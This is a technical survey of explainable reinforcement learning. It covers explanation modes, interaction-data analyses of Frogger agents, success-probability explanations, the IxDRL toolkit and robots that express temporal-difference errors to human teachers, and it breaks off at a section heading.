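# How autonomous agents explain themselves: during learning, after learning, in answer to questions, and when asking for advice

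## The four modes and the terms they rest on

An autonomous agent is a program or robot that chooses its own actions to carry out a task. Many learn how to act from experience, and the people who build or use them want to know what an agent has learned, why it did a particular thing and when not to rely on it. Explainable reinforcement learning is the research field that tries to answer these questions for agents that learn by trial and error.

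An agent can explain itself in four ways, called explanation modes. It can show its progress while it is learning, give an overview of its strategy once it has learned, answer a user's questions, or ask the user for advice when it is unsure. A mode is defined by when it happens and who starts the exchange.

### The terms, in a game of Frogger

Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a version of the arcade game Frogger, which is simple enough to illustrate all the basic terms. A frog starts on a strip of grass at the bottom of the screen. It must cross a road full of cars, a second strip of grass, and then a river, where it jumps from log to log until it reaches a lilypad at the top. Each lilypad holds one frog. The player completes a level by getting two frogs onto lilypads, after which the lilypads clear and the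 cars and logs speed up. The player has three lives per game and 100 moves per level, and loses a life when a car hits the frog, the frog jumps into the water, its log drifts off the screen, or the moves run out.

The agent is the player. At each time step it is in a *state*, the situation it has to act on. In this version a state consists of four features, one for each direction around the frog, and each feature takes one of six values: empty, water, car, log, lilypad or the edge of the screen. That allows at most 1,296 states. The agent does not see the whole screen, and road and grass both register as "empty", so different positions in the game can look identical to it. The agent therefore has only an observation of the true state, but Sequeira and Gervasio treat the two as the same because they assume the observation is enough for the task.

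An *action* is one of the moves open to the agent, here a hop north, south, east or west. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a number that measures how good or bad the immediate result was. The reward is 5,000 for reaching a lilypad, −200 for a death, −300 for running out of lives, and −1 for every time step, which discourages delay. The designer chooses these numbers and gives the agent no other description of the task. An *episode* is one complete run of the task, which in Frogger is one game. It ends when the agent has no lives left or after 300 time steps.

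The agent learns a *policy*, a rule that picks an action in each state. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state, while a stochastic one gives each action a probability. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less. A reward that arrives *t* steps from now is multiplied by γ to the power *t*, where γ, the *discount*, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, the 5,000 reward for a lilypad ten steps away counts as about 1,743 now.

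The *action value*, or Q-value, combines all this into one number for each pair of state and action. It is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and follows its policy afterwards. For the best possible policy the values satisfy this equation:

Q(s, a) = r + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, b)

Here r is the average immediate reward for action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next. The sum runs over all possible next states, and the maximum picks the best action b in each of them.

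Suppose a frog stands at the river's edge with a log in front of it. The figures here are invented and leave out the small penalty per step. Jumping north works nine times in ten and leads to a state worth 3,000. One time in ten the frog drowns, which brings a penalty of 200, and a new frog starts from a state worth 1,000. With γ at 0.9, the value of jumping is −20 + 0.9 × (2,700 + 100), or 2,500. If hopping east along the bank is worth 2,300, the agent jumps north.

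At first the agent knows neither the probabilities nor the rewards. Sequeira and Gervasio used Q-learning, a standard algorithm in which the agent guesses every value and then corrects its guesses as it acts. After each action, it shifts its estimate of that action's value towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Their agents did this for 2,000 games, trying lower-valued actions early on and settling on the highest-valued ones later.

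### Why a trained policy cannot explain itself

At the end of training, the frog at the river's edge has a value of 2,500 for the jump and 2,300 for the hop east. The frog can choose an action from these values, but they explain very little about the choice. The 2,500 combines the risk of drowning with the distance to the lilypad, and nobody can separate the two from the number alone. A safe jump to a state worth about 2,778 would have the same value. According to Sequeira and Gervasio, the "why" behind a decision disappears during learning as the policy converges. The agent ends up preferring one action over another, with no account of how the preference arose.

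Delayed rewards make this worse. Learning passes the value of a lilypad back, step by step, to the moves that led there, so that a hop on the road can come to have a high value although nothing in that state has to do with lilypads. An agent that plans is better placed, because it compares possible courses of action before it moves and can keep a list of those it rejected. A plain reinforcement-learning agent makes no such comparison at the moment of acting. (Some do plan while they learn, to improve their value estimates.)

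In their Frogger experiments, Sequeira and Gervasio gave one agent a penalty of 10,000 for dying in the river, twice the size of the reward for reaching a lilypad, and set its initial values to zero so that it had less incentive to explore. This agent never drowned in 2,000 test games, but it also never got past the first level. Cars killed it 3,604 times, and it ran out of moves 2,396 times. A well-tuned agent drowned 2,395 times over the same number of games and reached level 4.6 on average.

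The faulty agent's values show that north is a terrible move at the river, but not that the designer set one penalty far too high, which anyone repairing the agent would need to know. An explanation therefore has to draw on more than the finished policy. Much of the work on the four modes relies on interaction data, meaning the counts, estimates and logs an agent keeps of what it encountered, did and received.

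### The four modes

| Mode | When | Who starts | What the user learns | What the user can then do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing progress | During learning | The developer, by setting up the reporting beforehand | What the agent has picked up so far and where it is stuck | Continue or stop the training; change the rewards or the sensors |
| Policy summary | After learning | The user or developer, by calling for an overview | How the agent typically behaves, and where it does well or badly | Decide which tasks to hand over; send the agent back for more training |
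| User query (passive mode) | During or after learning | The user | Why the agent took an action, or what goal it is pursuing | Accept the action, correct the agent or ask again |
| Request for advice (proactive mode) | During or after learning | The agent | Where the agent is unsure | Choose the action or supply what the agent lacks |

The four modes in the table rest on two independent distinctions. An agent shows its progress while it is still learning and summarises its strategy afterwards. The other distinction is who speaks first, the user with a query or the agent with a request for advice. Because the two distinctions are independent, the modes can be combined.

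The developer of the frog that avoids water could interrupt training after 500 games and ask why the frog stays on the grass, which would be a user query during learning. A tester could ask the finished agent the same question. Agents can also request advice during or after learning. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that an agent could ask for guidance in situations it has rarely encountered, which are common early in training. They also describe an agent that commands a group of units in a combat game and meets a larger enemy force than any it trained against. Its choices may then spread almost evenly over several actions, a sign that it is uncertain and could use help.

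Advice given during training can shape the policy, whereas advice to a finished agent helps only with the decision at hand unless somebody retrains it. Timing also affects what an agent's behaviour shows about its abilities, because a learning agent makes some bad moves on purpose to find out what happens. Sequeira and Gervasio analysed data from 2,000 training games and 2,000 test games, but took their video clips only from the test games so that viewers would not mistake exploration for a lasting weakness.

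Whoever starts the exchange, the user or the agent, must first notice that something is wrong. A user can ask only about behaviour they have noticed. An agent must detect its own uncertainty before asking for advice, so it will not ask when it is confident but mistaken. An agent may also volunteer an explanation without seeking a response, which does not count as asking for advice.

### Where the division comes from

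The division goes back to a framework that Sequeira, Yeh and Gervasio (2019) proposed in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning through Introspection* for agents that analyse their own history. dblp lists the paper under the Explainable Smart Systems workshop at IUI 2019, in volume 2327 of the CEUR workshop proceedings. The analysis has three levels: the task, the agent's behaviour in it, and a combination of the two. According to the abstract, the results can convey a learned strategy, justify decisions, reveal preferences and goals, and identify circumstances in which the agent might need a user's advice. These uses recognisably include summaries, queries and requests for advice, but not progress during training.

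The word "modes" appears in the longer paper by Sequeira and Gervasio, who write that their framework suits "different explanation modes". They say it can be used during learning, to track progress and acquired preferences, or after learning, to summarise the most relevant parts of the experience. A user can also use it passively, by asking the agent about its goals or behaviour, or the agent can use it proactively, by consulting the user where its decisions are uncertain.

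This passage comes from the paper's closing discussion, and the experiment covered only one of the four modes. Sequeira and Gervasio recruited 82 people, who watched clips of trained agents. None of them followed an agent's training, questioned an agent or gave one advice. The division into four modes therefore started as a design idea, with evidence only for policy summaries.

Other researchers soon used the same kind of analysis to answer people's questions. *Interactive Explanations* (2021) uses a three-level introspection procedure to let people ask an agent "why" and "why not". The agent answers "why not" by comparing the chosen action with one alternative, and "why" by comparing it with all of them. Users can also see how safe an action is in a given state and change that value by hand if they think it is wrong.

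The idea of an agent that explains itself is older than this framework. Research on planning agents included debriefing, in which an agent records its internal state throughout a mission and later uses the record to explain its decisions. For example, a robot that had explored an area would give its supervisor a summary report, then answer questions about what it did and which alternatives it had considered. In the terms used above, a debriefing is a summary followed by user queries, both after the task. It does not cover agents that are still learning or that need help partway through a task.

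"Explanation mode" has another meaning in psychology. As *Self-Explaining Cognitive Agents* recounts, Malle distinguished three modes in which people explain intentional behaviour: by the beliefs and goals behind it, by where those beliefs and goals came from, or by the abilities that made it possible. Malle's modes classify explanations by content, whereas the four modes in this report classify them by occasion, so an answer to a user query could contain any of Malle's three.

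### Other ways of sorting explanations

Surveys of explainable reinforcement learning usually sort methods by scope and by whether the policy itself is readable. A local explanation covers a single decision, such as one jump onto a log, and a global explanation covers the agent's behaviour as a whole. An intrinsic method makes the policy readable from the start, for instance by having the agent learn a small decision tree. A post-hoc method adds an explanation to a policy that people cannot read directly. A developer can apply a post-hoc method to a checkpoint, a copy of the agent saved halfway through training, so "post-hoc" does not mean the same thing as "after learning".

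Explanations also differ in where they get their data. The survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021) distinguishes introspection, which uses the agent's internal data, from external frameworks, which explain an agent by observing it. It classifies the work of Sequeira and Gervasio as introspective because their agent builds a database of its past interactions.

These distinctions leave open who decides what needs explaining. In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Avni and Amir (2023) object that most methods in the field produce a fixed explanation that reflects the developers' intuition about what to explain and how. They cite social science findings that people explain things to each other in dialogue, and their own tool lets users describe a kind of behaviour and then shows them clips of the agent doing it. A tool can take users' questions without changing the scope of its explanations.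 *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) treats demonstrations of behaviour as a global explanation and uses them to answer users' queries. That method belongs with the policy summary if sorted by scope, but with the user query if sorted by occasion, because the user has to ask a question before seeing anything.

Sorting explanations by occasion is thus most useful for practical questions, such as whether the user has to know what to ask and whether there is still time to change the training. It does not show how an explanation works internally or whether it is faithful, that is, whether it identifies what actually produced the behaviour. Answering those questions still requires the older distinctions and separate tests.

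### Learning in language-model agents

The modes also apply to language-model agents, which are large language models that carry out tasks by calling tools over many steps, but for these agents "learning" covers two processes. The first is training by the developer, which adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Training normally ends before users start using the agent, so only the developer can watch it. People may still ask later what a round of training changed. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability*, an essay on training models to describe themselves accurately, mentions recent work in which models learn to explain how their weights differ after training.

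The second process is note-taking. Some language-model agents write down facts, preferences or lessons at the end of one task and read them at the start of the next. This may change the agent's behaviour even though its weights stay the same. For such an agent, "during learning" can last as long as somebody uses it, and the user can follow its progress by reading the notes and can correct them. But the notes are an incomplete record, since most of what determines the agent's behaviour is still in the weights.

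Language-model agents also produce explanations more easily than the Frogger agents, whose tables of action values need a separate system to translate them into sentences. A language model will answer almost any "why" question with a fluent reason, but its fluency is not evidence that the reason had anything to do with the action.

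## What an agent records about its own experience

The Frogger agents cannot describe what they do, but they can keep count of it. Sequeira and Gervasio had each agent maintain three tallies as it played: n(s), the number of times it visited state s; n(s, a), the number of times it took action a there; and n(s, a, s′), the number of times that action led to state s′. Dividing one tally by another gives an estimate of how the game responds to the agent:

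P̂(s′ | s, a) = n(s, a, s′) / n(s, a)

If a frog facing a log has jumped north 200 times and landed on the log 180 times, the estimated probability of landing is 0.9. The hat over the P marks an estimate.

The interaction data also include the action values Q(s, a), which Q-learning already computes, and the state value V(s), the value of the best action in that state. When the frog is at the river's edge, its best action is to jump, and V(s) is 2,500. The agent can collect all this using only counters and running averages, without changing the learning algorithm.

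A fuller record also includes the last time step at which the agent visited each state, the average reward for each action in that state, and the average prediction error. The prediction error is r + γ · max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a), which Q-learning reduces after each action.

Such a record is impractical to read directly. The well-tuned Frogger agent met 348 different states, so its action values alone fill 1,392 entries. Statistical tests therefore pick out the interestingness elements, the few situations that may be worth showing to a person.

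### Four analyses of the record

The frequency analysis uses only the visit count, n(s). In the Frogger experiments, a state was frequent if the agent visited it at least 15,000 times over 4,000 games, and infrequent if the agent visited it at most 150 times. The well-tuned agent had 18 frequent states and 8 infrequent ones. The agent with the oversized penalty for drowning had 14 frequent states and 35 infrequent ones, partly because it quickly learned to stay off the logs. These thresholds suit one game and one length of play, so a designer has to choose new ones for every task.

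Execution certainty measures how consistently the agent acts in a given state. The share of visits on which it took action a is p(a) = n(s, a) / n(s), and the *evenness* of these shares is

evenness(s) = −Σ p(a) · ln p(a) / ln N

where N is the number of available actions. The sum is the entropy of the distribution, which grows as the agent spreads its choices more widely. Dividing by ln N, the largest entropy possible with N actions, puts the result between 0 and 1. The following invented counts are for a state that a frog has visited 100 times:

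| North / south / east / west | Evenness |
|---|---|
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 1.00 |
| 50 / 25 / 15 / 10 | 0.87 |
| 50 / 50 / 0 / 0 | 0.50 |
| 97 / 1 / 1 / 1 | 0.12 |

In the last row, the 97 jumps north contribute 0.030 to the entropy and each of the other three actions contributes 0.046. The total is 0.168, and dividing by ln 4, or 1.386, gives 0.12. Sequeira and Gervasio classed a state as certain at 0.1 or below and as uncertain at 0.85 or above, so a state where the frog makes the same choice 97 times in 100 falls just short of certain. If the frog splits its choices evenly between two moves, the state scores 0.5 and is not classed as uncertain.

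The well-tuned agent had 33 certain states, many of them on the river, and 8 uncertain ones, mostly on the road with cars trapping the frog near the edge of the screen. The agent that avoided water had 2 certain states and 14 uncertain ones. An even spread across actions does not always mean the agent lacks knowledge, since several actions may be equally good. This distinction matters when the agent has to decide whether to ask for advice.

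The same formula works on the estimated transition probabilities, where high evenness means an action's outcome is hard to predict. This exposed a weakness in a third Frogger agent, which could see cars from much farther away than the other two. It had 20 unpredictable transitions, compared with 9 for the well-tuned agent. One of its least predictable moves was hopping north near the left border of the road, where it could not see cars entering the lane above.

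The third analysis, transition value, compares a state's value with the values of the states that have followed it. A state is a local maximum if V(s) ≥ V(s′) for every state s′ that the agent has reached from it in one step, and a local minimum if V(s) ≤ V(s′) for all of them. The well-tuned agent's maxima were states in which the frog sat on a log facing a lilypad. Its minima included the starting position, where the frog returns after dying or succeeding.

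The starting position after a success is a minimum because the value of the next state counts only rewards still to come. The reward for the lilypad arrives as the frog leaves the log, and the new frog at the bottom of the screen has the whole crossing ahead of it.

Finally, the sequence analysis looks for the most likely path from a minimum to a maximum. If each step depends only on the current state and action, the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

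P(path) = P̂(s₁ | s₀, a₁) · P̂(s₂ | s₁, a₂) · … · P̂(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, aₙ)

The probability of a path is the product of its step probabilities, so three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 give about 0.65. (The accepted manuscript of the Frogger paper prints a sum instead, which would give an impossible probability of 2.6.) A standard shortest-path algorithm can find the most probable path if each step is given a length of −ln P̂, because minimising the total length maximises the product. The well-tuned agent had 28 sequences that counted as certain, and the water-avoiding agent had 6. Since the estimates pool all games, a likely path can join steps that never occurred together in the same game.

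### Which element serves which mode

Sequeira and Gervasio used these elements for the clips in their user study, and they suggest ways to use the elements in the other modes. The table includes their suggestions and a few other uses that follow from the definitions.

| Element | What it indicates | Mode it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent states | Typical behaviour | Policy summary |
| Infrequent states | Situations in which the agent has little experience | Request for advice; policy summary |
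| States with an even spread of actions | Situations in which the agent is undecided | Request for advice |
| Actions with unpredictable outcomes | Moves whose effect the agent cannot foresee | Request for advice |
| Local maxima and minima | What the agent seeks and avoids | User query about goals |
| Likely sequences from minimum to maximum | How the agent gets from difficulty to a goal | User query about goals; policy summary |
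| Actions with a low reward but a high value | Choices that look wrong to an observer | User query about an action |
| Average prediction error over time | Whether the agent's estimates are improving | Showing progress |

Not every agent produces every element. If all states have similar values, the maxima and minima mean little, and a policy that always acts in the same way has no uncertain states. Sequeira and Gervasio found that their analyses revealed little about agents with monotonous behaviour.

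### Recording during training, after it, or both

Sequeira and Gervasio let the system's user decide which part of an agent's history to record. Recording either half alone omits something that an explanation may need.

A record of the finished agent shows how it behaves now, but contains almost nothing about the actions it has given up. The test record of the agent that avoided water, for example, doesn't include the drownings that taught it to stay away. If the agent no longer jumps from some state s, n(s, jump) is zero, so the counts can't be used to estimate what jumping there would do or to answer a user who asks "why not jump?" Evenness also becomes less informative, because a finished agent nearly always takes its highest-valued action, even when the second-best is almost as good.

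A record of training alone has the opposite problem, because it mixes the final policy with exploration and with older policies the agent has abandoned. Suppose an agent tried each of four actions 250 times in some state during training, then went north on all 100 visits during testing. The evenness is 1 in the training record and 0 in the test record. Pooling the two gives 0.99, which would mark the state as highly uncertain although the agent now always goes north there.

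Sequeira and Gervasio pooled all 4,000 games to capture both the difficulties of learning and the resulting policy. The record of last visits recovers some of the timing that pooled counts lose. The water-avoiding agent stopped visiting 16 states within the first 40 per cent of its history, compared with 2 for the well-tuned agent. Separate tallies for training and testing would preserve more of this timing but would take twice the memory.

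### The probability of success

Evenness and action values mean little to people who have not studied reinforcement learning. In *Explainable robotic systems*, Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020) propose using the probability that the robot will complete its task if it takes a given action, which is more familiar. They compare two explanations for why a robot went left, one that the action value was −0.181 and the other that this gave it a 73.6% chance of reaching the goal.

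Cruz and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot that has to cross a floor of six rooms to reach a table. Two symmetrical routes lead from the first room to the last, and each of the four rooms in between has an exit that takes the robot off the floor and ends the attempt. The robot can go left, go right or stay where it is. It earns 1 for reaching the table and −1 for leaving the floor. They computed the probability of success in three ways.

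In the memory-based version, the robot lists every state it passes through and the action it takes there. When an attempt succeeds, it credits each entry on the list with a success. The probability of success for an action in a state is the number of successes divided by the number of times the robot took that action there. After 50 attempts, the figures for the first room were 48% for left, 70% for right and 64% for staying, so the robot could justify going right. Because these figures cover the robot's whole history, including early mistakes, they can lag behind its current ability.

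Cruz and colleagues give the memory use of this version as s × a × l × n, where s is the number of states, a the number of actions, l the average length of an attempt and n the number of attempts. But their published procedure empties the list before each attempt and keeps only running totals, so a careful implementation should need much less memory.

In the learning-based version, the robot learns the probability alongside its action values, in a second table of the same size:

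ℙ(s, a) ← ℙ(s, a) + α · [φ + ℙ(s′, a′) − ℙ(s, a)]

Here φ is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise, a′ is the next action, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far each new experience shifts the estimate. With α at 0.3, an estimate of 0.5 rises to 0.59 when the next state and action are together rated 0.8. The update has no discount because success counts the same however long it takes. The second table takes s × a in memory, and a robot with too many states for a table needs a second neural network instead.

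The introspection-based version stores nothing extra. It starts from the idea that an action value is roughly the final reward R shrunk by the discount once for every remaining step, and converts the value into a percentage:

P(success) ≈ (1 − σ) · (½ · log₁₀(Q(s, a) / R) + 1)

The designer supplies σ, the degree of randomness in the robot's movements, and the procedure limits results to between 0 and 1. If σ is 0, an action value equal to the full reward gives 100%, one equal to a tenth of the reward gives 50%, and one equal to a hundredth gives 0%.

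Cruz and colleagues chose this curve because it resembles the results of the other two versions. Its output is a rescaled action value, which will mislead in some tasks. With a discount of 0.9, a robot that is certain to reach its goal in 22 steps has an action value of about a tenth of the reward, so the formula gives it a 50% chance of success. The formula also gives no result for negative values, such as the −0.181 in their example.

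In the six-room task, the approximation worked fairly well. Cruz and colleagues took the memory-based figures as the standard and measured how much the others differed from them over 300 attempts. The introspection-based version had a mean squared error between 0.0045 and 0.0095, or a typical gap of 7 to 10 percentage points. The learning-based version was off by 10 to 13 points. For comparison, they added random noise to the memory-based figures, which put them off by 13 to 16 points. When the robot's movements were partly random, the learning-based estimate for going right was slightly further off than the noisy one.

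Cruz and colleagues also applied the introspection-based version to a simulated robot arm that sorts six objects using camera images. After training, the arm could report a 59% chance of success if it grabbed an object first and 38% if it moved left. They did not compare these percentages with how often the arm finished the task. They called a trial with a physical robot and an end-user a proof of concept, so the claim that lay people understand such explanations better remains a hypothesis. *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios* (Schroeter, Cruz and Wermter, 2022) later extended this work to tasks without a fixed end.

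### Agents whose states cannot be counted

Tallies work in Frogger because the same few hundred states recur. An agent that plays the arcade game Breakout from the screen receives four greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels at each step. A table with a row for every possible input would be too large to store, and nearly all of its rows would stay empty. So such agents use deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks compute the policy and the values.

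Sequeira and Gervasio expected some of their elements to carry over directly. A policy network already outputs a probability for each action, so the agent doesn't need to estimate them from counts. Other elements need additional components, such as a network that predicts the next state.

*IxDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) turned this plan into a software toolkit. The toolkit runs a trained agent many times and logs the outputs of the agent's networks at each time step, along with the observation, action and reward. It then converts the log into up to seven measures, each between −1 and 1. The calculations use only data from the current and earlier steps, so the toolkit could also run while the agent is working.

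| Measure | How the toolkit computes it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Value | State value, rescaled over all runs | Closeness to a goal |
| Confidence | 1 − 2 × evenness of the action probabilities | Where guidance or training may help |
| Goal conduciveness | Slope of the state value over recent steps | Sudden gains or setbacks |
| Incongruity | Reward plus discounted new value, minus previous value | Outcomes that differ from the estimate |
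| Riskiness | Gap between the best and worst action values, or between the two most probable actions | Where a wrong choice would be costly |
| Stochasticity | Spread of the predicted distribution of returns | Randomness in the environment |
| Familiarity | Agreement among several networks that predict the next state | Regions the agent has rarely explored |

Familiarity takes over the role of n(s). The agent trains several prediction networks on different samples of its experience. They tend to agree where they have seen plenty of data and to diverge where they have not. If d is the distance between two predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the number of networks, then

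familiarity = 1 − (2 / K²) · Σ d

with the sum running over all pairs. Complete agreement gives 1. This measure requires an agent that learns such an ensemble, and only one of the three agents in the experiments did. Visit counts, the simplest item in the Frogger record, are thus among the hardest to replace.

Riskiness also means different things for different types of agent. For an agent with action values, the gap between the best and worst values indicates what is at stake. For an agent with only a policy, the toolkit uses the gap between the probabilities of its two most likely actions, so a strong preference counts as high risk even if every action would be safe. Sequeira and Gervasio acknowledge that this version of riskiness is usually close to the confidence measure.

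They tested the toolkit on 1,000 runs each of Breakout, Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), and a combat task in the strategy game StarCraft II. They stopped training before the agents were optimal so that there would be weaknesses to find. Hopper performed very well, with an average total reward of 3,415 and little variation, yet its average confidence was −0.8. Its low confidence often meant that the choice of action did not matter. For example, its confidence in controlling the foot joint rose to about 0.3 as it prepared to jump and was lowest in mid-air, when moving the foot has little effect.

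For Breakout, Sequeira and Gervasio grouped the runs by their average measures, without using scores or remaining lives. One of the five groups contained 70 runs in which the agent opened a way past the sides of the wall and let the ball destroy it from above. Another contained 190 runs from late in the game, in which the agent failed to hit the last few bricks. The groups matched recognisable behaviour. Fourteen groups scored best on a standard measure of fit, but the researchers chose five to keep the groups a useful size.

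In StarCraft II, the agent assigned high values mainly to situations where it had acquired aircraft that the defenders of its main target could not shoot down. To find such patterns, the toolkit trains a second model to predict each measure from readable features, such as the number and type of units, and then calculates how much each feature contributed to the prediction. Because these calculations explain the second model's predictions, they explain the agent only as far as that model is accurate.

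Sequeira and Gervasio did not run a user study of the toolkit. Their experiments show that the measures vary with an agent's situation, but not whether seeing them helps people judge the agent.

### The log of a language-model agent

A language-model agent typically leaves a text log of the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's replies, and each tool call with its arguments and result. Many systems add times, error messages and costs. Some also keep the reasoning the model wrote before acting, or a summary of it. Agents that take notes have a file that carries over from one task to the next.

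The software around an agent records the agent's tool calls and their results, and the model adds sentences such as "I checked the file because the test failed". A reader can use the software's entries to confirm that the agent opened the file, but not that the failed test was the reason.

The log lacks most of what the Frogger record contains. The model's input at each step is the whole text so far, which almost never recurs exactly, so visit counts would nearly all be 1. An ordinary log also contains no action values or list of alternative actions. If a provider supplies probabilities, they are for the next fragment of text rather than for whole actions, and the same action can begin with many different words.

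A developer can recover part of the missing information by rerunning the model from the same point. If the model calls one tool in 97 of 100 runs and three other tools once each, the evenness formula gives 0.12, as it did for the frog. The developer first has to decide which calls count as the same action. Checking a single decision this way takes 100 model runs, which have to take place in a copy of the environment if the actions have real effects, such as sending an email.

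## Showing progress while the agent is learning

Two kinds of people need to follow an agent's progress during training. A teacher gives the agent feedback or instructions and has to judge what it still needs to learn. A developer decides whether to continue training, stop it or change the reward.

Developers usually watch a score curve, which plots the total reward per episode during training. A rising curve means that the agent is collecting more reward, but the agent may be learning the wrong thing. For example, the frog whose designer set the penalty for drowning at 10,000 points loses more than 30,000 points in a game if it drowns three times, but only about 1,000 if it dies three times on the road. Its curve would climb steeply as it learned to stay out of the river, even though it can't complete a level without crossing the river. A developer who watched a few games would quickly notice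 the problem.

*Towards Transparent Robot Learning through TDRL-based Emotional Expressions* (Broekens and Chetouani, 2021) points out that someone watching an agent learn cannot tell an exploratory move from a bad move that the agent believes to be good. A teacher should correct the mistake but leave the exploration alone. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) notes that human students show how much they have understood through nonverbal signals, which robots typically don't give their teachers.

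### Gaze before an action

*Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2005) used a video game to study teaching. In the game, a simulated robot, Sophie, learns to bake a cake. Sophie has to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The player can use the mouse to send a reward between −1 and 1 at any moment, and Sophie learns from these rewards by Q-learning. Sophie also receives a penalty of 0.04 for each step that doesn't reach the goal. A disaster, such as putting the eggs in the oven, brings a penalty of 1 and restarts the task.

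At first, 18 people trained Sophie without any display of what it had learned. They gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of a session. Many said they gave more rewards once they concluded their feedback was helping. They could also attach a reward to a particular object, but many stopped, and several said it didn't seem to work. They were right, because the algorithm treated all rewards alike. The trainers were evidently forming a picture of the learner and adapting their teaching to it, so Thomaz and Breazeal set out to make that picture more accurate.

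In the modified version, before Sophie acts, the program lists the actions whose values are within a small margin of the highest. Sophie then looks at the object involved in each action for one second. Suppose the margin is 0.05, and picking up the flour has a value of 0.40, the eggs 0.38 and the spoon 0.10. Sophie looks at the flour, then at the eggs, and picks up one of them at random. If the player clicks on the eggs during those two seconds, Sophie chooses only among actions that involve the eggs. As the values move apart, the list gets shorter and Sophie acts sooner.

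According to MacQuarrie's (2012) summary, *Teachable Robots* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2008) compares two groups of players who could guide the robot Sophie, only one of which saw its extended gaze. The players who saw the gaze gave more guidance when Sophie was uncertain and less when it was certain. The gaze therefore improved the timing of the teaching, which may or may not make the robot learn faster.

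MacQuarrie does report more efficient learning after two other changes to the game. One let players guide Sophie's next action as well as reward its last one. The other made Sophie undo an action, where possible, after negative feedback, which also showed the player that the feedback had arrived. But both changes altered how Sophie used the feedback, so we can't credit the gains to the display alone.

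Close values, like an even spread of actions, can also mean that several options are equally good. If the order of flour and eggs doesn't matter, Sophie will keep hesitating between them even after mastering the task.

### Expressing the temporal-difference error

The prediction error that an agent can keep in its interaction data is better known as the *temporal-difference error*. Written with state values, it is

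δ = r + γ · V(s′) − V(s)

where V(s) is the value of the state the agent has just left and V(s′) the value of the state it has reached. A positive error means that the step went better than the agent's estimate, and a negative error means that it went worse. Broekens and Chetouani propose that a robot should express a positive error as joy and a negative one as distress.

With the earlier figures for the frog at the river's edge, a successful jump onto the log gives an error of 0 + 0.9 × 3,000 − 2,500 = 200, and the frog shows some joy. If it drowns and a new frog starts, the error is −200 + 0.9 × 1,000 − 2,500 = −1,800, and the frog shows strong distress.

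The jump succeeds nine times in ten, so the average error is 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 1,800 = 0. The frog's estimate is already correct, and its expressions reflect only luck. An observer who sees one burst of distress can't tell whether the frog still has something to learn.

In a task without chance, the agent's errors become smaller and rarer as its value estimates stabilize, as Broekens and Chetouani show with an agent in a 10-by-10 maze. A neutral face would therefore indicate that the estimates have stopped changing. This can happen when the agent has mastered the task or when it has settled into a poor routine, like the frog that stays on the grass.

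Broekens and Chetouani define hope and fear as the anticipation of positive and negative errors. To compute them, the agent needs a model of its environment so that it can simulate possible futures. In an earlier simulation of an agent on a slippery slope beside a cliff, the computed fear increased when the agent was closer to the edge and when it simulated more. The emotion words are labels for these calculations, and Broekens and Chetouani warn against taking them literally. They also doubt that the labels always suggest the right expression. For example, a robot that keeps failing might communicate better by looking frustrated than by looking distressed.

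In an imagined scenario, a household robot wanders around a bedroom on its first day. Its owner thinks it is lost and leads it away. If the robot had looked happy because its exploration was going well, the owner might have let it carry on. The paper describing this scenario argues for a position without testing it on people who teach robots.

*Towards Transparency of TD-RL Robotic Systems with a Human Teacher* (Matarese and Sciutti, 2020) tested a similar display on 23 people. The humanoid robot iCub had to learn a sequence of balls on a table, and the participants gave feedback with a joystick on a scale from −100 to 100. In one session, the robot only pointed at the balls. In the other, its face reflected the temporal-difference error, and it looked at a ball before pointing to it. When it was uncertain, it first moved its hand in mid-air.

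People on average began their feedback halfway through the plain robot's pointing movement, but while the expressive robot was still looking at the ball. They also rated the expressive robot as more likeable and more lifelike. The earlier feedback seems to be a response to the robot's gaze, which shows its next action rather than an emotion, although Matarese and Sciutti conclude that an emotional response is enough to make a robot transparent to its teacher. They do not report whether the robot learned the sequence any better.

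Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens (2023), in *The Role of Simulated Emotions in Reinforcement Learning*, did measure learning. They asked 61 people to teach the small humanoid robot NAO to turn its eyes red, green or blue on command. Each participant taught one of three versions of the robot, assigned at random: one without emotions, one that expressed joy, distress, hope and fear through poses and phrases, and one that also named the colour it hoped for or feared.

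The researchers found no significant difference between the robots with and without emotions in how many attempts they needed, how their learning progressed or which colours the teachers chose. The only difference that remained after correction for multiple comparisons was that people rated the robot with emotions as more novel, at 3.69 against 3.24 on a five-point scale.

Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens attribute this result to the task. Teachers could easily follow what the robot had learned without any help, and its emotions gave them no reason to do anything differently, since they still had to teach it blue even if it was afraid of blue. They also chose every colour themselves, so the robot never did anything on its own that they might have wanted to interrupt. The researchers had fixed the rewards in the program to rule out misunderstandings, so teachers could decide only the order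 of the colours. With about 20 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, and it did not test a task in which teachers would need the information.

Showing the robot's knowledge more directly has not clearly worked either. *Unveiling the Learning Curve* describes an experiment by Hirschmanner and colleagues in which the robot Pepper learned words for objects and actions. Pepper showed what it knew by pointing and looking at things in one version, and by displaying its current vocabulary on a tablet in another. The researchers found no significant increase in transparency, although people felt more in control the more they used the system.

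### Reusing the teacher's instructions

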